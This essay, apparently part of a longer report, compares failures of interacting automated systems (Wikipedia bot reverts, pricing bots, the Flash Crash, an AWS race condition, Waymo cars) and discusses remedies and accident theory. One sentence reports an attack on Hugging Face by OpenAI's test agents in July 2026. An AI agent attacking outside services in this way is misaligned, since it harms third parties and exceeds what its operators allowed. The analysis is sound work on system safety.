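| Wikipedia references | Delete part of a reference (a bug); restore it | Opposed rules, while the bug lasted | 41 reverts in four days on one article | Damaged references on 15 pages | Editors | The developer switched one bot off |
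| Wikipedia redirects | Point old titles at the newest one | None | Months between edits | None | Researchers, who first took it for a fight | Nothing needed stopping |
| Internet routes | Prefer a neighbour's path to your own | Opposed rules | Endless in theory | Lost data in bad cases | Theorists; operators of large networks | Ranking customers' routes first prevents it |
| Two Amazon price lists | Charge slightly less than the rival; charge 27% more | Feedback loop | Weeks | A book at an absurd price | A customer | One seller, presumably by hand |
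| US futures market, 2010 | Sell 9% of recent volume; resell quickly | Feedback loop of uncertain gain | Minutes | Losses for some traders | The exchange's computers | Probably a five-second halt |
| Amazon's DNS records, 2025 | Apply new plans; delete old ones | Race condition, then overload | Moments, then 14.5 hours | At least $500 million for US companies, on one estimate | Engineers | Engineers, by hand |
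| Servers that answer errors | Answer every message | Feedback loop | A fraction of a second per reply | No known attack | Researchers | A lost message, if replies don't multiply |
| Office networks, 2003 | Find, patch and infect more computers | Overload | Weeks | Disrupted companies | Network staff | Staff cleaned the machines |
| A lane of cars on cruise control | Keep a set gap | A disturbance that grows from car to car | Seconds | A sharp slowdown in a test | Researchers | The last driver took over |
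| San Francisco's dark junctions, 2025 | Ask a person before crossing | Overload | Hours | Blocked streets | Waymo and other road users | Waymo suspended its service |
| Two out-of-office programs | Answer every message | Feedback loop | Seconds per reply | Thousands of messages a day | Writers of e-mail standards | A label or a weekly limit |

### Owners, rivals and false alarms

Common ownership did little to prevent trouble. Amazon ran all three Enactors, and Waymo ran all the cars that waited for its staff at dark junctions. One owner's programs also tend to be copies of each other, so they can all fail in the same way at once. But a single owner can make repairs quickly. AWS started to install its fix within five days, whereas the looping servers have many owners and suppliers, and their repairs are still patchy.

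Rivals aren't much more likely to write conflicting rules than people with a common goal are. The booksellers were competitors and the Wikipedia developers were loosely colleagues, yet both pairs of programs had incompatible rules. Rivalry matters more once a clash has begun, because a bot's developer who hears about it usually wants to end it, while a trading firm may be making money from a falling market.

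The speed of an interaction affects how soon people notice it. Mathbot and FrescoBot took about 230 times as long as AnomieBOT and Cyberbot II to make 41 reverts, and only the faster exchange drew prompt complaints.

The table includes the redirect bots because their edits looked like a fight. A fight is real if the programs would keep changing the page even when people left it alone. Mathbot and FrescoBot would have gone on indefinitely, but Xqbot and Darknessbot would have stopped, since each acted only after somebody renamed the article.

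### Speed, cost and undoing

A rough formula helps explain why some failures did so much more harm than others:

lasting harm ≈ errors per hour × hours until somebody stops them × average cost of an error × share that nobody can undo

Nobody has measured most of these terms, so the formula only organises the comparison. Mathbot and FrescoBot score close to zero on almost everything except time, and Wikipedia keeps every old version of a page. In Amazon's case, deleting a single record caused widespread disruption because so many services depended on it. The race took moments, and most of the 14.5 hours went on undoing its effects.

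The formula doesn't include how capable the programs are. The sell program worked from a percentage, and the Enactors compared plan numbers. Ash and Flux, two agents built on language models, were far more capable, but their nine-day conversation cost very little. The comparison isn't quite fair, because damage depends heavily on what people connect a program to, and nobody had put Ash and Flux in charge of a market or a cloud region.

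The Flash Crash seems at first to fit badly, because it was very fast but did rather little lasting harm. Limn puts the temporary loss at about a trillion dollars in half an hour, most of it in under five minutes, but prices recovered almost completely. *What (If Anything) is Wrong with High-Frequency Trading?* argues that no flash crash has come close to breaking the financial system, unlike the crisis of 2008. It attributes the quick rebounds to people knowing that faulty algorithms, not bad economic news, caused the falls.

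That explanation is doubtful for 6 May 2010. Many firms paused their programs that afternoon to find out whether something was wrong, and the official account came months later. Still, the recovery suggests that how easily effects can be undone matters more than speed. The remedy was incomplete because exchanges cancelled trades only if the price had moved at least 60%, so someone who sold shares at half their earlier price still took the loss.

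The German petrol stations are a harder case. Nothing there happened especially fast, and nothing malfunctioned. A station can change a price in minutes, yet drivers may have paid too much for years because they couldn't see what prices would have been under competition, and the owners had no reason to tell them. How long an error lasts therefore depends on who can see it and who gains from it, which may matter more than any property of the programs.

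The programs' capability can matter too. A few fixed rules could not have produced the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents in July 2026. More capable agents can make new kinds of error, including ones their owners haven't prepared to undo. A dozen cases that became known because somebody wrote about them are not enough to establish how much each factor contributes in general.

### What it would have cost to foresee

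| Case | Could somebody have worked it out from the rules? | What it would have taken |
|---|---|---|
| Mathbot and FrescoBot | Yes | Reading two short rules together |
| AnomieBOT and Cyberbot II | No, because of the bug | Finding a fault that the developer had missed |
| Xqbot and Darknessbot | Yes, though not when people would rename the page | Reading one rule |
| Internet routes | In principle | Private policies and possibly an impractical amount of computing |
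| The booksellers | Yes | One multiplication and a few days of watching prices |
| The Flash Crash | The risk, but not the sequence | Other firms' programs |
| Amazon's DNS records | Yes | A small model that matched the current code |
| Servers that answer errors | Yes | Up to 30 test messages for each protocol |
| Welchia | Yes | Remembering the Slammer worm from that January |
| Cruise control | Yes | One inequality, or a road test with several cars |
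| Dark traffic lights | Yes | Estimating how many cars would ask for help at once |
| Out-of-office programs | Yes | Imagining two people away in the same week |

Most of these checks are easy once somebody has thought of them, but it is hard to decide where to look. Geiger and Halfaker identified 6,522 bot accounts across Wikipedia's languages, which make about 21 million pairs. At one minute per pair, comparing them all would take one person 40 years without a break. Many of those bots never ran at the same time or edited the same pages, but a reviewer would have to establish that first.

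Letting programs run and watching for trouble can make sense if errors do little harm and are easy to undo. Wikipedia takes roughly this approach. It would be a poor approach for a stock market, where a crash may be the first sign of trouble.

A review for the UK Government proposed a more ambitious way to foresee problems in financial markets, using national-scale simulation comparable to weather forecasting. The simulation would estimate the chances of different outcomes and find unexpected ways the whole system could fail, without trying to predict particular prices. This would help with cases like the Flash Crash, where no firm knows the rules that all the other firms' programs follow. But the simulation would also need those rules, or good guesses about them, and firms keep changing their programs.

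Researchers disagree about how predictable such programs are. Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues write in *Machine behaviour* (2019) that contact with the world and each other can lead agents to behave in new ways that nobody could predict precisely. In their 2024 review, Tsvetkova and colleagues describe machines' behaviour as generally predictable and persistent. They cite the 2017 Wikipedia study in support, although that study called interactions between bots as unpredictable as those between people. Both descriptions can be true if only the individual bots are predictable, but in most of the cases above their interactions were predictable too.

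### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow would probably have expected some of these failures. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he developed a theory of "normal accidents", published in 1984. He argued that a system with complex interactions and tight coupling will sooner or later have a serious accident, however careful its operators are. Complex interactions are those in which parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators struggle to understand, and tight coupling means that trouble spreads before anyone has time to step in.

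Complex interactions differ from linear ones, in which a part affects only its neighbours in the sequence of production. *A discussion on the implementation of the Polar Code*, an article on training for ships in icy waters, notes that complex interactions often result from feedback loops that designers added for efficiency. The 9% rule was such an addition, because it let a large sale go ahead without a trader watching every order.

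Perrow also warned that safety devices can cause accidents by adding complexity. Amazon's outage fits his warning, since features that AWS had added for reliability helped cause it.

Researchers on "high-reliability organisations" gave a more hopeful answer. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which face serious hazards but have good safety records. They credited habits such as constantly looking for small failures, having several people check the same thing and letting the people closest to a problem decide. *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes the political scientist Scott Sagan's summary of their assumption that a well-designed organisation can make up for the known weaknesses of the people in it.

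Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) criticise both sides in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. Perrow rated whole industries for complexity and coupling, but his ratings predict accidents poorly. Nuclear weapons rate high on both, yet none had detonated by accident. Mining is very dangerous despite its fairly low ratings. Perrow admitted he might have partly inferred an industry's rating from how often it had accidents, which would make the argument circular.

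The case for high reliability has a similar weakness, because the researchers picked organisations that were already safe, and these organisations' habits may not be what made them safe. According to Leveson and colleagues, air traffic control is safe largely because its designers made it loosely coupled. They divided the sky into sectors and kept aircraft far enough apart that a controller has time to correct a mistake.

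The most useful criticism here is that both sides treat accidents as the result of something failing. Leveson and colleagues give the example of the Mars Polar Lander spacecraft. Its legs produced a brief signal as they unfolded during the descent, as engineers expected. The software, following its specification, treated the signal as a landing and switched off the engines. The craft crashed even though every part worked. The heater and the cooler are a harmless version of the same problem, and making either machine more reliable would not solve it.

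The cases also show that the safety of a local decision depends on what others nearby are doing. Any sailor on an aircraft carrier is allowed to call off a landing, because the sky around the ship is usually empty. At a busy airport, a pilot who abandons a landing could fly towards another plane that is taking off. The trading firms' individual decisions to pause in 2010 resemble the airport case, because each pause was harmless only while other firms kept trading. A driverless car that stops in the middle of a junction poses much the same problem.

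Min and Borch (2022) apply both theories to finance in *Systemic Failures and Organizational Risk Management in Algorithmic Trading*. From 189 interviews and fieldwork at a trading firm, they conclude that automated markets are tightly coupled and complex enough to be prone to large accidents, and that firms could reduce some of the risk by adopting ideas from high-reliability research. That seems reasonable for errors inside a firm, but it helps less with interactions between firms, because even a very careful firm doesn't control its rivals' programs.

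Regulation has the same gap. *AI ethics and systemic risks in finance* describes rules that require each firm to limit its orders, test its algorithms and be able to halt them in an emergency. The article criticizes regulators for assuming that one firm's mistake leads directly to a disorderly market. Such rules might well catch a faulty program, but they could miss problems caused by the interaction of two sound ones.

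Perrow's two properties, complexity and tight coupling, are a better guide to how severe these accidents are than to whether they are inevitable. Wikipedia is complex but loosely coupled, so its clashes stay small, while Amazon's region was both complex and tightly coupled. Designers can change the coupling, as air traffic control did and as Amazon plans to do by dividing DynamoDB into separate units, so an accident is "normal" in Perrow's sense only while the design stays the same.

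### Which remedy for which mechanism

Conflicting rules need either a common standard or a single writer. A standard makes the rules compatible, as the Washington thermostat code does. The best support for a standard comes from routing, where Gao and Rexford proved that networks settle on stable routes if they follow three conditions. The field evidence is weaker than the proof because operators had commercial reasons to follow the conditions anyway.

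When only one program makes changes, no second program can undo them. Wikipedia's move to Wikidata shows that keeping one copy of the links saves bots a lot of work, but it is weaker evidence that this prevents conflicts between bots, which were already rare. The tests with coding agents give more direct evidence, since one agent given both requests did far better than two working unaware of each other.

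Feedback loops need damping, which lowers the gain, or a circuit breaker, which stops the loop at a limit. The ring-road experiment is among the best evidence for damping, because the traffic waves returned when the researchers stopped it. But damping can also do harm, as route flap damping did when it cut off networks that were recovering. The evidence for circuit breakers is mixed too. The five-second halt in 2010 seems to have worked, but it is only one case, and China withdrew its breaker within days.

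Loops with a gain of exactly one are easier to stop. Because nothing grows, only one program needs to stop replying, and a label or a limit on replies is enough to make it stop.

Preventing a race condition requires checking, at the moment of writing, that the program's information is still current. Both models of Amazon's outage support this, since the race disappeared when the crucial steps became indivisible. A lock alone isn't enough, because it controls which program may write but not whether that program's information is current.

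An overloaded service needs a limit on how much work it accepts. AWS got its server managers working again after limiting new work and restarting them, but it did both at about the same time, so the limit may not fully explain the recovery. Waymo instead plans to send fewer requests.

A named maintainer helps with every mechanism, since somebody has to choose the standard or correct the check. Rahwan and colleagues compare a program to a dog, whose owner is responsible if it bites a passer-by. The best evidence comes from Wikipedia's real bot fights, which ended when the bots' developers stepped in. Old servers that nobody supports any more show what happens without a maintainer. But a maintainer needs time to respond, and the worst of the Flash Crash was over in minutes, so in a fast system the maintainer's main job is to set the limits beforehand.

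### Two research programmes

*Machine behaviour* has 23 authors from fields including computer science, economics and biology. They want scientists to study programs in the way that others study animals, by observing what they do in their surroundings. They borrow four questions from the biologist Nikolaas Tinbergen, which Xqbot and Darknessbot can illustrate:

- Mechanism: what triggers the behaviour? Here it was a double redirect.
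- Development: how did the program acquire it? A person wrote the rule, and the bots did not learn it from experience.
- Function: what does it do for people, so that they keep the program running? It takes readers to the right page.
- Evolution: what earlier code and choices does it descend from? Both bots used the pywikibot library, which is why they behaved alike.

Researchers can ask these questions about one machine, a group of machines, or machines and people together. Rahwan and colleagues give Wikipedia's bots and flash crashes as examples of group behaviour, and think that function and evolution have received too little attention. The Wikipedia research supports their view, since researchers largely dispelled the idea that the bots were fighting by asking what the edits were for.

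They also warn against treating machines too much like animals or people, and warn of legal obstacles to research. Companies keep their code and data secret, and a researcher who tests a platform from outside may have to break its terms of service, with unclear legal consequences. Eisen needed only a public web page, but outsiders will probably never be able to check the 2010 trading records.

*A new sociology of humans and machines* focuses more on people. In it, Tsvetkova and colleagues argue that machines also change how people treat each other. They therefore recommend that researchers compare groups of people, groups of machines and mixed groups, and test whether it matters if people know which members are bots.

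Tsvetkova and colleagues advise designers to train machines separately for dealing with people and with other machines. The case of Waymo's honking cars gives this advice some support, since a rule that worked among human drivers failed when the cars were among other Waymos. They also recommend negative feedback, which pushes a system back towards its earlier state, and modularity, which keeps trouble in one part from spreading.

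Some experiments in their review suggest randomness as a less obvious remedy. When groups of people had to coordinate across a network, adding a few bots that sometimes acted at random helped them reach a solution sooner, especially when the solution was hard to find. Randomness would also help Alice and Bob's telephones, which keep calling each other at the same moment, but not Mathbot and FrescoBot, which have no solution to find.

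The review's main advice to policymakers is to protect diversity. Trading algorithms that react alike to the same news can all sell at once. On Wikipedia, by contrast, when the anti-vandalism bot ClueBot NG went offline, other bots and human editors eventually removed the vandalism, though more slowly than usual.

However, diversity also produces opposed rules. Wikipedia's editions had different naming conventions, and a common standard removes such differences. The two recommendations are compatible if programs differ internally but share rules for the things they all change. E-mail already works roughly like this, since many different programs use one standard label for automatic replies.
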